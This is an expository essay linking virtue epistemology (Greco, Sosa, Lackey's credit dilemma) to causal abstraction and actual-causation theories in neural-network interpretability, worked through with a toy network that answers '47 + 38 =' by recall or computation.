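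John Greco explains the "because" in causal terms. In *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2004), he argues that people know something only if their reliable abilities are an important and necessary part of the causes of their believing the truth. He compares two catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr., only the first of which is to Griffey's credit. In the first, Griffey leaps and catches the ball at full stretch. In the second, he trips, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove.

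A factor is "important" here if it is *salient*, meaning that a correct explanation would have to focus on it. Greco thinks salience depends on what is abnormal and on our interests. Sparks explain a fire in most buildings, but not in a welding shop, where there are always sparks. A person's abilities are salient by default, because people rely on one another for information, but something abnormal can be salient instead. If someone reads the right time from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, the coincidence, not their eyesight, explains why they are right.

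Greco speaks of a necessary part of a *set* of causes, which is closer to the NESS test than to the but-for test. If "necessary" meant passing the but-for test, neither route would get credit in versions 1 and 2 of the two-route network.

### Lackey's dilemma

In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) argues that no notion of credit can do what these accounts require. In her main example, Morris arrives at a Chicago station and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby happens to know the city extremely well and tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where the tower is, but he is right because of the passerby's abilities, not his own.

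Her second example is a well-known puzzle about luck. Fiona sees a barn from her car and believes it is a barn, but it is the only real one in an area full of façades that she couldn't have distinguished from barns. Many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, yet her eyesight did far more to make her right than Morris's abilities did for him. So if credit requires a large contribution, Morris gets none and lacks knowledge, but if a small contribution is enough, Fiona gets credit and has knowledge.

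Among defenders, Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows, since he unreflectively accepted what a stranger told him, while Greco suggests that Morris can tell good informants from bad ones. Lackey answers that Morris can tell a sober adult from a drunk one, but this doesn't explain why he is right about the tower. And if knowing required him to spot a plausible liar, almost nobody could learn a stranger's name by asking. Greco also argues that people can share credit, and has since developed this into the view that knowledge from testimony is a joint achievement of speaker and hearer.

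Sosa gives Morris partial credit, just as a quarterback gets partial credit for a touchdown pass that also depends on the rest of the team. Sosa accepts that Fiona has a basic kind of knowledge. But he denies even partial credit in another kind of lucky case, where someone reasons well from misleading evidence to a conclusion that happens to be true. He says the person's competence then explains why they hold the belief but not why it is correct.

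Lackey replies with the case of Isabella, who spends three days on a long mathematical proof. Her roommate removes a negation sign one night and adds one somewhere else the next. The two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Her competent work is surely part of why she is right, so she deserves partial credit, but she was too lucky for her true belief to count as knowledge.

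A more recent reply, Ólafsson's *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission* (2025), lowers the requirement for testimony. It holds that someone can know something from testimony only if there was a genuine achievement somewhere in the chain of speakers, though that achievement may fall short of knowledge. This keeps a link between knowledge and credit, but the credit need not belong to the person who ends up knowing.

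### What a threshold would measure

Both accounts treat knowledge as all-or-nothing but define it using quantities that come in degrees. In Sosa's account, competences can be more or less reliable and credit can be partial. Greco requires sufficient reliability and an appropriate level of salience. Both accounts therefore need a threshold, and it matters which quantity the threshold applies to.

Salience is a poor test of whether a correct answer is to the credit of a competence. Gardiner's *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience* describes a code that an outside expert breaks for a team. The team's assistant reads the decrypted message, and so does a disguised spy who glimpses it from across the room. The spy's extraordinary eyesight is salient and the assistant's ordinary reading isn't, yet both know what the message says. Salience also varies with the person asking. When a student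 uses a borrowed calculator in a test, his mathematical skill is salient to his teacher, while the calculator is salient to the classmate who lent it. Similarly, an engineer who curates training data and one who designs networks might explain the same right answer differently, even though the network is the same.

Credit might instead depend on how much the ability contributed. Adam Carter has argued that knowledge must be due more to virtue than to luck. That comparison is difficult to make in a network, because luck isn't a component that contributes to the output. Gardiner rejects size as a criterion altogether, since people can know something despite contributing little, or fail to know it despite contributing a lot. She notes that Greco himself had stopped treating the role of ability as a matter of quantity by *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology* (2012).

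Reliability is the best candidate of the three. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Greco's *Achieving Knowledge* describes an intellectual skill as reaching the truth about similar matters in a high enough proportion of cases. Gardiner adds that this proportion depends on the environment. For example, Fiona can distinguish barns from houses, which is enough to identify barns in most places but not among barn façades.

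John Turri doubts that knowledge requires reliability. In experiments described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 80 percent of people attributed knowledge to someone who had perceived or remembered something correctly, whether that person was right 10 percent or 90 percent of the time. Turri also argues that no other achievement requires reliability. Greco would partly disagree, since he thinks a poor fielder who makes a spectacular catch gets applause but not the kind of credit Griffey gets. For a network, the dispute is mostly about the word "knowledge". Whether Turri or Greco is right, an engineer needs a measure of the network's reliability to judge whether one right answer is a reason to expect others.

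### Four ways of being right

The table shows four ways a network might arrive at 85. In the third, the computing route contributes 2.5 and a memorised fragment M contributes 1, and the answer is again right when the total push z is at least 3. In the fourth, only the computing route is active, and it makes two mistakes. One component drops the carry (A = 1), which by itself would give 75. Another adds an unwanted 1 to the tens digit (B = 1), which brings the answer back to 85.

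| Situation | Equation | Actual causes under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes suffice | z = 4R + 4C | The pair of R and C |
| Computation is an idle backup | CW = C and not RW; z = 4·RW + 4·CW | R, and also RW |
| General method plus a fragment | z = 2.5C + M | C, and also M |
| Two errors cancel | tens digit = 8 − A + B | A, and also B |

In the last row, two mistakes are causes of a right answer. The verdict is correct, since the answer would have been wrong if only one of them had occurred, but it doesn't show that they are mistakes. More generally, a theory of actual causation that considers only this prompt can't separate Sosa's two questions, why the network answered "85" and why "85" was correct. A component that is stuck and pushes towards "85" whatever the prompt can cause the right answer on "47 + 38 =", just as a working adder can. We have to change the prompt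 and see whether the answer changes with it to tell the two apart.

Crediting a correct answer to a competence combines two claims. The token-level claim is that a particular mechanism produced this answer. The type-level claim is that the same mechanism, working in the same way, would get a high enough proportion of similar questions right.

Where both routes suffice, each produced the answer, so the token-level claim holds for both. If the computing route also works on other sums, the answer is to the credit of the network's competence at addition. The recall route's contribution doesn't remove this credit, just as, in Greco's view, a person still deserves credit for a joint success when others perform outstandingly. The 2005 definition and the NESS test fit this verdict better than the 2015 definition because they count each route as a cause on its own.

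**Computation is an idle backup.** The type-level claim is true of the computing route, but the token-level claim is false. Greco's parallel example is Charlie, who has excellent reasons to think that he will catch his connecting flight. He believes it only because he longs to see his fiancée, so his good reasons played no part in his being right.

Testing this network on new sums would be misleading. It would get them right, because the backup computes any sum the network hasn't stored, and a researcher might conclude that it had also computed 47 + 38. The test has to isolate the mechanism that produced the original answer, which was recall. With the computing route ablated, the recall route would fail on every sum it hasn't stored. The network as a whole is still competent at sums, since it recals the ones it has stored and computes the rest. The correct answer is therefore to the credit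 of the whole network, though not of the part that adds.

**A general method plus a memorised fragment.** The computing route supplies 2.5 of the total push of 3.5, or 71 percent, which would pass most thresholds for a main contribution. But if it also contributes 2.5 to every other sum, the network will get all of them wrong unless a fragment helps. If the computing route instead contributes 3.2 and the fragment 4.8, the route's share is only 40 percent, but 3.2 is enough to get new sums right without a fragment. A threshold based on share would therefore credit the wrong network.

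The harder case is a computing route that usually contributes more than 3 but contributed only 2.5 on this prompt. The route is generally reliable and was a cause of the right answer, but its contribution was not enough on its own. Partial credit seems appropriate, and there may be no further fact about whether the answer was "really" due to the general method.

Lackey distinguishes being fully responsible for part of what is correct from being partly responsible for all of it. If the general method supplied the 8 in "85" and memory supplied the 5, each would deserve full credit for one digit, whereas two routes that both contribute to the whole number would share credit for it. A remembered fact such as 7 + 8 = 15 may still belong to the general method if the network uses it in every sum that needs it, since people who add on paper rely on such facts too.

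**Two errors cancel.** This is Isabella's case inside a network. How reliable the mechanism is depends on how we describe it, a difficulty philosophers call the *generality problem*. Suppose each error occurs on 10 percent of sums with a carry, independently of the other. The procedure is right on 82 percent of these sums: the 81 percent where neither error occurs and the 1 percent where both do. When it drops the carry, it is right only 10 percent of the time. When it makes both errors, it is always right. Linda Zagzebski prefers broad descriptions, though she thinks empirical research should settle how finely to divide up abilities. A broad description gives 82 percent here, which might well be enough for credit, even though this particular answer was right by luck.

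A better test is whether the two errors are connected. If the second occurs whenever the first does, they cancel every time, and together they form an odd but sound way of handling the carry. If they are independent, the right answer was luck. A researcher could switch off the first error to see whether the second disappears. Because the same feature of a sum might trigger both, the researcher could also count how often they occur together on other sums. Both errors are causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition in either case, so whether the answer is to the network's credit depends entirely on what happens on other occasions.

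### Whether recall is a competence

Greco counts remembering correctly as an ability, and Sosa and others list memory among the intellectual virtues. By Sosa's definition, a competence must make success likely in the performances that come from it. If the recall route produces only sums it has stored correctly, nearly all its answers are right. It may be more reliable than the computing route, though over a much smaller range of sums. A correct answer that comes from recall can therefore be to the credit of a competence, but that competence is memory for certain sums, not addition.

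Some recall is not reliable even in this limited sense. Suppose that the route responds to the first few characters of a prompt and outputs 85 for every sum from 47 + 30 to 47 + 39. That answer is correct for 47 + 38 and wrong for the other nine sums. The case resembles Fiona's among the façades. If Sosa's verdict on her carries over, the correct answer is apt. Greco and Gardiner would say that the route lacks the ability that these prompts require. Lackey objects that a driver who reliably recognizes trees and horses in the same fields surely has reliable eyesight. Gardiner replies that reliability depends on the subject matter, just as a neighbour may be a good source on baseball and a poor one on French history. For the same reason, a good record on sums such as 12 + 5 is little evidence that recall is reliable on sums that start with 47.

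Recall also raises Lackey's original problem. A model that remembers "47 + 38 = 85" is right partly because whoever wrote the training texts was right, much as Morris is right because of the passerby. If those texts had repeated the same mistake many times, the model might have recalled the mistake instead. So some of the credit for a recalled answer seems to belong outside the network. A computing route also comes from training on text, but it can correctly answer sums that were not in those texts.

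### Crediting language models with knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to knowledge in a language model. A survey by Millière (2026) describes a dispute over whether the models' performance comes from human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching. The two-part account of credit suggests that this dispute needn't have a single resolution, because one model may produce some of its right answers through such capacities and others through pattern matching.

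Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five definitions of knowledge from epistemology to language models, including one based on intellectual virtue. They find that language model researchers use the term inconsistently, and they survey 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about it. They also discuss using interpretability to distinguish a model that recalls a fact from one that guesses it, since a correct answer alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

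Others deny that the models know anything but still evaluate their outputs. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), language models have no beliefs, but their outputs function as claims to knowledge, and people can ask whether a model had adequate grounds for them. A model that tells a customer when a package will arrive, without access to tracking data, has made an unjustified claim even if the package arrives on time. Applying this standard to "85" would still require finding out where the answer came from.

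Ólafsson applies Sosa's notion of competence to AI. He calls a system narrow if it is competent in a particular domain, and general if it could also assess its own competence. He argues that only a general system, if one existed, could earn enough credit for its predictions to count as knowledge. That is a much higher standard than aptness, which even a heartbeat can meet. A network that cannot assess its own competence might therefore lack knowledge on Ólafsson's view, even if its correct sums are to the credit of a competence at addition.

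Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, comes closest to requiring both a causal claim and a general one. She asks whether language models have *tacit knowledge*, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule describes an internal structure that guides the system's behaviour. Behaviour that fits the rule is not enough, because the same behaviour can fit several rules. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might be using their ears or their pupils. One of Davies's conditions, *causal systematicity*, requires a common cause behind all the transitions from input to output that the rule covers.

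Budding argues that some language models probably meet Davies's conditions, though she calls the evidence preliminary and notes that philosophers dispute whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. One of her examples is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed a model's internal representation of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then gave other answers consistent with the new location, such as that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. One internal change affected answers to many related prompts, which is good evidence for a type-level claim. It doesn't show that the edited structure produced any particular earlier answer, because a second structure holding the same fact could have produced that answer while the first was only a backup.

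## What causal abstraction defines about a computation

Davies's notion of tacit knowledge requires one internal structure behind many of a network's answers. Researchers often test for such a structure using *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed causal model, here the network, and a simpler one, here an algorithm that a person can follow. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this relation can provide a "gold standard" for interpretability. An engineer might hope that knowing which algorithm a network implements would also tell us what produced each of its answers.

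### Intervening and translating

The most general form of the relation is *exact transformation*, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. It needs two translation rules. The first, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the algorithm an exact transformation of the network if

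τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω can translate. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

How much a causal abstraction establishes depends on how many inputs and interventions it covers. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) show that if two unrelated models have only one input each and no interventions are allowed, each model is an exact transformation of the other, because the map τ can send every state to the one state that the other model reaches. For the same reason, a single run of a language model on "47 + 38 =" fits both an algorithm that looks up the sum and one that calculates it. Distinguishing the two requires other inputs or interventions.

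Beckers and Halpern also object to letting the analyst choose ω freely. In one of their models X2 copies X1, and in another the two variables are unconnected. If we translate "set X1 to 1" in the first model as "set both variables to 1" in the second, and allow no other kind of intervention, each model again counts as an exact transformation of the other. They prevent this by deriving ω from τ, so that the translation of states determines which interventions match.

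### Grouping neurons into variables

Beckers and Halpern expect *constructive abstraction* to be the most common form in practice. It uses an *alignment map*, which assigns each variable of the algorithm a separate, non-overlapping group of network components. The map also specifies which values of the group correspond to each value of the variable. The description omits any components outside these groups.

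In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a simplified model of a vote replaces 99 voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's total. Fixing one voter's choice has no clear counterpart in this model because the group's total also depends on the other 32 voters, so interventions have to set a whole group at once.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm sets B1 to 1 if the first pair matches and B2 to 1 if the second pair matches. It then sets C to 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

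Their network for this task has four inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of four units, and one output. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with 0. Call the inputs x1 to x4, the units of the first hidden layer g1 to g4, and those of the second h1 to h4. Multiplying out the three matrices gives these equations, in which any negative result becomes 0:

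| Layer | Equations |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | g1 = x1 − x2; g2 = x2 − x1; g3 = x3 − x4; g4 = x4 − x3 |
| Second hidden layer | h1 = g1 + g2 − g3 − g4; h2 = g3 + g4 − g1 − g2; h3 = g1 + g2; h4 = g3 + g4 |
| Output | h1 + h2 − 0.99·h3 − 0.99·h4 |

The units g1 and g2 are equal exactly when the first pair matches, and together they correspond to B1. The units g3 and g4 correspond to B2 in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. An output of 0 translates to C = 1, and a positive output to C = 0.

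In the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second does not. We run the network on this input and intervene by setting the first two hidden units to 0 and 1, the values they take on the input 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair doesn't match.

| Stage | Ordinary run | Run with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
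| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0 |
| Translated state | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 | B1 = 0, B2 = 0, C = 1 |
| Algorithm run directly | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 | B1 set to 0, B2 = 0, C = 1 |

The last two rows agree, as exact transformation requires. (Geiger, Harding and Icard print the two output weights of 0.99 without minus signs. The output after the intervention would then be 1.98, which translates to the wrong answer. A longer treatment of a similar network, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* (2025), has the minus signs in its output formula.)

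The match holds only for hidden values that some input produces. No input activates both of the first two units, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. If an experimenter forced both units to 1, an alignment map that only checked whether they were equal would translate them as a match in the first pair. But if the second pair matched, the network would output 0.02, as if the first pair did not match. The alignment map therefore has to leave such values untranslated.

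Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment map combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging variables into groups, and merging values. Merging values can affect causal claims. The researchers cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at anything red. If we say that a target's crimson colour caused a peck, we wrongly suggest that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Merging all shades of red into one value removes this suggestion.

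### Rotating activation space

Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the task with two pairs and could not find separate groups of neurons for B1 and B2, but they found the algorithm after rotating a hidden layer's values into new coordinates.

An example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows why rotation helps. Two variables, each 0 or 1, determine the values of two neurons through a rotation of 20 degrees. When both variables are 1, the neurons' values are 1.28 and 0.60. If only the first variable changes to 0, they become 0.34 and 0.94. Because changing one variable changes both neurons, an experimenter who sets only one neuron alters a mixture of the two variables. Rotating the neurons' values back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that the experimenter can set separately.

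Such a change of coordinates is a *translation*. It loses no information, because we can always reverse it. For Geiger, Harding and Icard, a network *implements* an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. Most work on language models permits only linear translations, such as rotations. Some restriction seems necessary, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that without one, a network would count as implementing almost any algorithm for its task.

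### Swapping values between inputs

An *interchange intervention* sets a variable to the value it takes on a different input. In a network, this is a form of activation patching. The network processes the *base* input, and the *source* input supplies the new value, so *Parasite Features* (2026) calls the operation a source-to-base intervention. To test an algorithm, the experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, then compares their outputs.

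Suppose that an algorithm for addition has a variable for the carry. The base is "47 + 38 =", which has a carry of 1, and the source is "42 + 31 =", which has none. Putting the source's carry into the base makes the algorithm answer 75. The experimenter then patches the part of the network that is supposed to hold the carry. The two match on this test if the network also answers 75, but not if it still answers 85. The score for a whole set of tests is

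interchange intervention accuracy = tests with the same output ÷ all tests.

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm ordinarily agree.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues tested a larger hand-built network on the two-pair task, where the objects are three shapes. The task has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, or 531,441 when B1 and B2 come from two different sources. They checked the interventions by computer, and the network's results always matched the algorithm's.

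For trained networks, researchers can learn the rotation with *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until the patched network's answers match the algorithm's as closely as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a learned rotation of this kind in arguing that Llama relies on base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

The match is rarely perfect in a trained network, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the network's reasoning, as a matter of degree. Measuring it requires three choices: how to compare two states, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the outputs, scores them as the same or different, and averages the scores. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*,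 Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use a stricter measure based on the largest discrepancy.

These choices can matter a great deal. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare ordinary addition with a simpler model that adds only multiples of ten, with numbers rounded down to the nearest ten. If two numbers round down to 40 and 30 but add up to 85, the simpler model gives 70, while the true sum rounds down to 80. The simpler model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. Its average error is 4.5, its largest error is 10, and it is exactly right 55 percent of the time.

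Faithfulness in this sense also differs from an algorithm's share in producing an answer. Suppose someone proposes that version 1 of the two-route network is right exactly when the recall route holds the sum, ignoring the computing route. To test this, we can use the four combinations of R and C as inputs and put each source's value of R into each base. The proposal predicts a wrong answer whenever the source has R = 0, but the network is still right if the base has C = 1. This happens in 4 of the 16 tests, so the proposal's accuracy is 75 percent. But recall supplied half of the push when both routes were active and none when only the computing route was.

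### Which of two routes caused one answer

The correct algorithm for version 1 gives a right answer if R or C is 1. To make this a genuine abstraction, suppose that each route consists of two neurons, r1 and r2 for recall and c1 and c2 for computing, and contributes 4 only when both of its neurons are on. R is 1 if r1 and r2 are both on and 0 otherwise, and C is defined the same way from c1 and c2. The total push is 8 with both routes on, 4 with only one on, and 0 with neither. The network and the algorithm agree in all four cases, so the abstraction reproduces the redundancy exactly.

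On a prompt where both routes hold the sum, we still need a theory of actual causation to determine what caused the right answer. The but-for test, the 2005 and 2015 Halpern–Pearl definitions, and Albantakis and colleagues' measure give four different verdicts on the same algorithm, so we can't tell which verdict is right just from knowing that the network implements that algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to imagine what more we could demand of an explanation of only one precisely defined pattern of inputs and outputs, in one network at one time. In version 1, we already know what each route wrote and what would happen without it, so they could reasonably say that nothing is left to discover and that the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "cause".

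The reply doesn't work for version 2. If we ignore RW and CW, the same algorithm is also a constructive abstraction of version 2. Someone who knows only that a network implements "R or C" therefore can't tell whether both routes wrote to the output or only one did. To tell, they would need a more detailed algorithm that includes RW and CW.

The theory of implementation also allows a variable to be a cause in the algorithm when the matching variable in the network has no effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the task with two pairs. In this circuit, D2 compares the relations in the two pairs in a single step and passes the result to C. D1 records whether the first pair matches but affects nothing. We can translate this circuit into the original algorithm by letting B1 be D1 and B2 be 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, B1 = 1 is a but-for cause of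 C = 1 in the algorithm, but setting D1 to 0 in the circuit leaves C unchanged.

The translation is still exact because setting B1 in the algorithm corresponds to a more complicated operation on the circuit, which also replaces the equation for D2. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count this as implementation, although they grant that many people would not. They think such a case may let us control the circuit without explaining it well. The difference between control and explanation is crucial when we ask what produced a single answer, because D1 played no part in producing C.

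Causal abstraction is more useful for assessing the other requirement for crediting an answer to a competence, that the mechanism would also work on similar questions. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that an algorithm helps to predict answers to new inputs if the network encodes the algorithm's variables in a way natural for that network. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which locating such variables, using only linear translations, helped predict how models would handle variants of a task. In one task, models had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variants gave the price in different currencies.

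### Actual causes at two levels

A researcher could combine the two theories by finding an algorithm that the network implements and then applying a definition of actual cause to that algorithm. This would avoid a search through billions of components, but it would require some guarantee that causes in the algorithm correspond to causes in the network. Beckers and Halpern mention actual causation across models as a topic for future work, and think it could be useful to say that an event in a detailed model caused an event in a simpler one.

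Even under exact constructive abstraction, the causes in the algorithm and the network may not correspond one to one. In the four-neuron network above, the algorithm has one minimal cause under the 2015 definition, the pair of R and C. Turning off one neuron from each route is enough to make the answer wrong, so the network has four minimal causes: r1 with c1, r1 with c2, r2 with c1, and r2 with c2. Translating the algorithm's cause back into neurons gives the set of all four, which is not a cause because it isn't minimal. At both levels, though, the answer depended on both routes together.

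*From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes* (Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski, 2022) proves a closer correspondence in a different formalism, the situation calculus, which is a logical language for describing sequences of actions. The *primary cause* of an outcome is the action that makes it true, provided the outcome stays true afterwards. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made the primary cause possible or effective.

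In their example, a robot updates its software, travels to an emergency and carries out a rescue. At the higher level, "rescue" is a single action, and the outcome is that the robot has helped. At the lower level, "rescue" is a short program that either clears rubble or evacuates people. The rescue is the primary cause of the outcome at both levels, and the journey is an indirect cause. The software update is not a cause at either level.

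Banihashemi and colleagues prove that if a higher-level action is the primary cause of an outcome, then the program that carries it out is the only primary cause at the lower level. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The higher-level description is a *sound* abstraction, meaning that every detailed model has a matching higher-level model.
2. Every lower-level action is part of carrying out some higher-level action.
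3. If a relevant fact holds both before and after a higher-level action, it also holds at every step in between.

The third condition excludes cases where the first action achieves the outcome, but the second briefly undoes it and then restores it. In such cases, the first action would be the cause in the higher-level description, but the second would be the cause in the lower-level one. Carrying indirect causes down to the lower level also requires complete information about the initial situation at that level. Going from the lower level to the higher one requires the abstraction to be *complete*, meaning that every higher-level model has a matching lower-level one.

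The theorem shows that actual causes can correspond across levels, but its definition of a cause is hard to apply to neural networks. Suppose we treat each layer's contribution to the running total as an action. In version 1, if the recall route writes in an earlier layer than the computing route, the total reaches 4 and the answer is already right before the computing route adds anything. Recall would then be the primary cause and computation would not be a cause, although each contributed 4. If the order of the layers were reversed, computation would be the primary cause and recall would not be a cause. Patrawala and colleagues also found that layers often reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, so the third condition may fail in many language models.

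### Assigning algorithms to inputs

Accuracy averaged over many inputs doesn't show whether an algorithm describes the network well on some inputs and badly on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an algorithm that passes 70 percent of its tests is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose assigning different algorithms to different inputs, which brings causal abstraction closer to claims about individual answers.

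Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it solved all 1,000 possible sums. They then tested, layer by layer, whether the network represented a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the total. In layers 1 to 4, it represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total remained. In the layers between, every other hypothesis was only partly accurate. Of the three partial sums, the sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

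To assign inputs to hypotheses, Pîslar and colleagues first test each hypothesis twice on every pair of inputs, swapping which input is the base and which is the source. The pair scores 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the hypothesis passes neither, one or both tests. For each hypothesis, the procedure then builds a large group of inputs whose average pair score is at least a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest of these groups to its hypothesis, removes those inputs, and repeats the process with the rest. Any inputs left over go to the trivial hypothesis that the network somehow holds the final answer. The *strength* of the combined explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the other hypotheses.

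In layer 7, combinations of hypotheses covered more sums than any single hypothesis at accuracy thresholds of 90 percent and above, but not at 80 percent. A second experiment used logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, no single hypothesis was perfectly accurate on more than about half of the inputs, while one combination was perfectly accurate on 75 percent and another on 88 percent. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, also use results from pairs of inputs, but to separate the inputs that an algorithm explains well from those it does not, and to identify what distinguishes them.

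The groups in these experiments may not represent different routes to an answer. The combination that covered 75 percent of the logical expressions joined the hypothesis that layer 10 still held part of the original expression, such as the value of X, with the hypothesis that the network had already worked out "X" or "not X" by that layer. These could be two stages of the same calculation, reached at different layers on different inputs. For each input, the combined model activates the variables of only one hypothesis and leaves the others empty, so it resembles the switch in version 4. It can represent two routes acting at once, as in version 1, only if one of the hypotheses already includes both.

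The assignment can also be arbitrary for exactly the prompts where several routes could have produced the answer. In version 1, suppose the recall hypothesis is "the answer is right when R is 1" and the computing hypothesis is "the answer is right when C is 1". We could assign prompts with C = 0 to the recall hypothesis and those with C = 1 to the computing hypothesis, or assign prompts with R = 1 to recall and those with R = 0 to computing. Both assignments cover every prompt with perfect accuracy, but a prompt where both routes hold the sum falls under the computing hypothesis in the first and the recall hypothesis in the second.

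This happens because the disputed prompt's group contains only prompts where the route under test holds the sum. Swapping values within the group never turns that route off, so the tests can't show that the other route would have been enough. The scores are the same for version 2, where the first assignment would attribute the answer to a computing route that wrote nothing.

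## How the verdict depends on the chosen variables

In version 2 of the two-route network, whether the computing route helped cause the right answer depends on which other variables the causal model includes. The table starts with a model that has only C and the answer, with recall left in the background, and then adds variables without changing how the earlier ones behave. The verdicts follow the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition.

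| Variables besides the answer | Is C = 1 a cause of the right answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C | No | Recall works in the background, so the answer is right whatever C is |
| C, R | Yes | The answer depends on C once we set R to 0 |
| C, R, RW, CW | No | Returning CW to its actual value of 0 makes the answer wrong |
| C, R, RW, CW, N | Yes | The answer depends on C once we set N to 1 |
| C, R, RW, CW, N, P | No | Returning P to its actual value of 0 makes the answer wrong |

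N represents an invented bypass and is 0 on every prompt. If an experimenter forces N to 1, the answer comes directly from C. P is the bypass's output, so it is 1 only if N and C are both 1.

Halpern (2014) proves in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that a verdict can alternate in this way indefinitely. Each change from "no" to "yes" in the table requires forcing a new variable to a value it would not otherwise have taken in that run. If such values count as abnormal, and no witness may be less normal than what actually happened, then an added variable can turn a "yes" into a "no" but not the reverse, so the alternation stops.

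This stability seems to have a serious drawback in version 2. Recall is not a cause in a model with only R and the answer, so if adding variables could not change that verdict, recall would never count as a cause.

Halpern also uses extra variables to correct verdicts. He takes five examples where critics thought the definition was wrong, and argues that each description fits two stories that people would judge differently. A more careful model separates the stories, and the definition then gives the expected verdict on each. The same approach can correct a verdict of the 2001 definition, which wrongly counted a head as a cause when the head retrieved a memorized sum but a closed gate kept that sum from the output. If we add a variable for what passes through the gate, its actual value is 0. Resetting it to 0 in the witness situation makes the answer wrong, so the definition no longer counts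 the head as a cause.

Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. This applies both to the variables and to the contingencies the modeller takes seriously. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that modellers must therefore justify their choices. They propose some principles, but think that applications will need far more.

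### Verdicts that survive a change of model

Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, objects that adding or removing an inessential variable, either along the path from cause to effect or leading into it, changes the verdicts of existing theories. Gallow's own theory is *model-invariant*, meaning that removing such a variable never changes its verdict. It also counts a preempting cause as a cause, but does not count a switch as one. Andreas and Günther treat the 2021 version of Gallow's theory as the strongest competitor to their own.

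The theory starts from production, which Gallow defines as an uninterrupted process of departures from *default* states. Something remains in its default state unless something else acts on it. Causation is a weakened form of production, and Gallow argues that invariance requires all of this weakening.

Defaults are necessary because the same equations can describe both preemption and a threat that cancels itself. Suppose that component K adds a misleading signal and also activates component L, which makes the signal harmless. Let M be 1 when the signal is absent, and let A be 1 when no other component would add it. The two cases then match line by line:

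| Recall with a backup | A threat that cancels itself |
|---|---|
| RW = R | L = K |
| CW = C and not R | M = A and not K |
| The answer is right if RW or CW is 1 | The answer is right if L or M is 1 |

Here R suppresses the backup directly instead of through RW. Recall caused the right answer, but K doesn't seem to have caused it, just as the boulder doesn't seem to have caused the hiker's survival. According to Gallow, the cases differ because a value of 1 represents activity in CW but the absence of a signal in M.

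Gallow says that no theory of this kind is complete without an independent account of defaults. For the simple neuron diagrams in the paper, assuming that inactivity is the default is enough. That assumption is less safe for a language model, so an experimenter who adopted the theory would have fewer decisions to make about variables but more about defaults.

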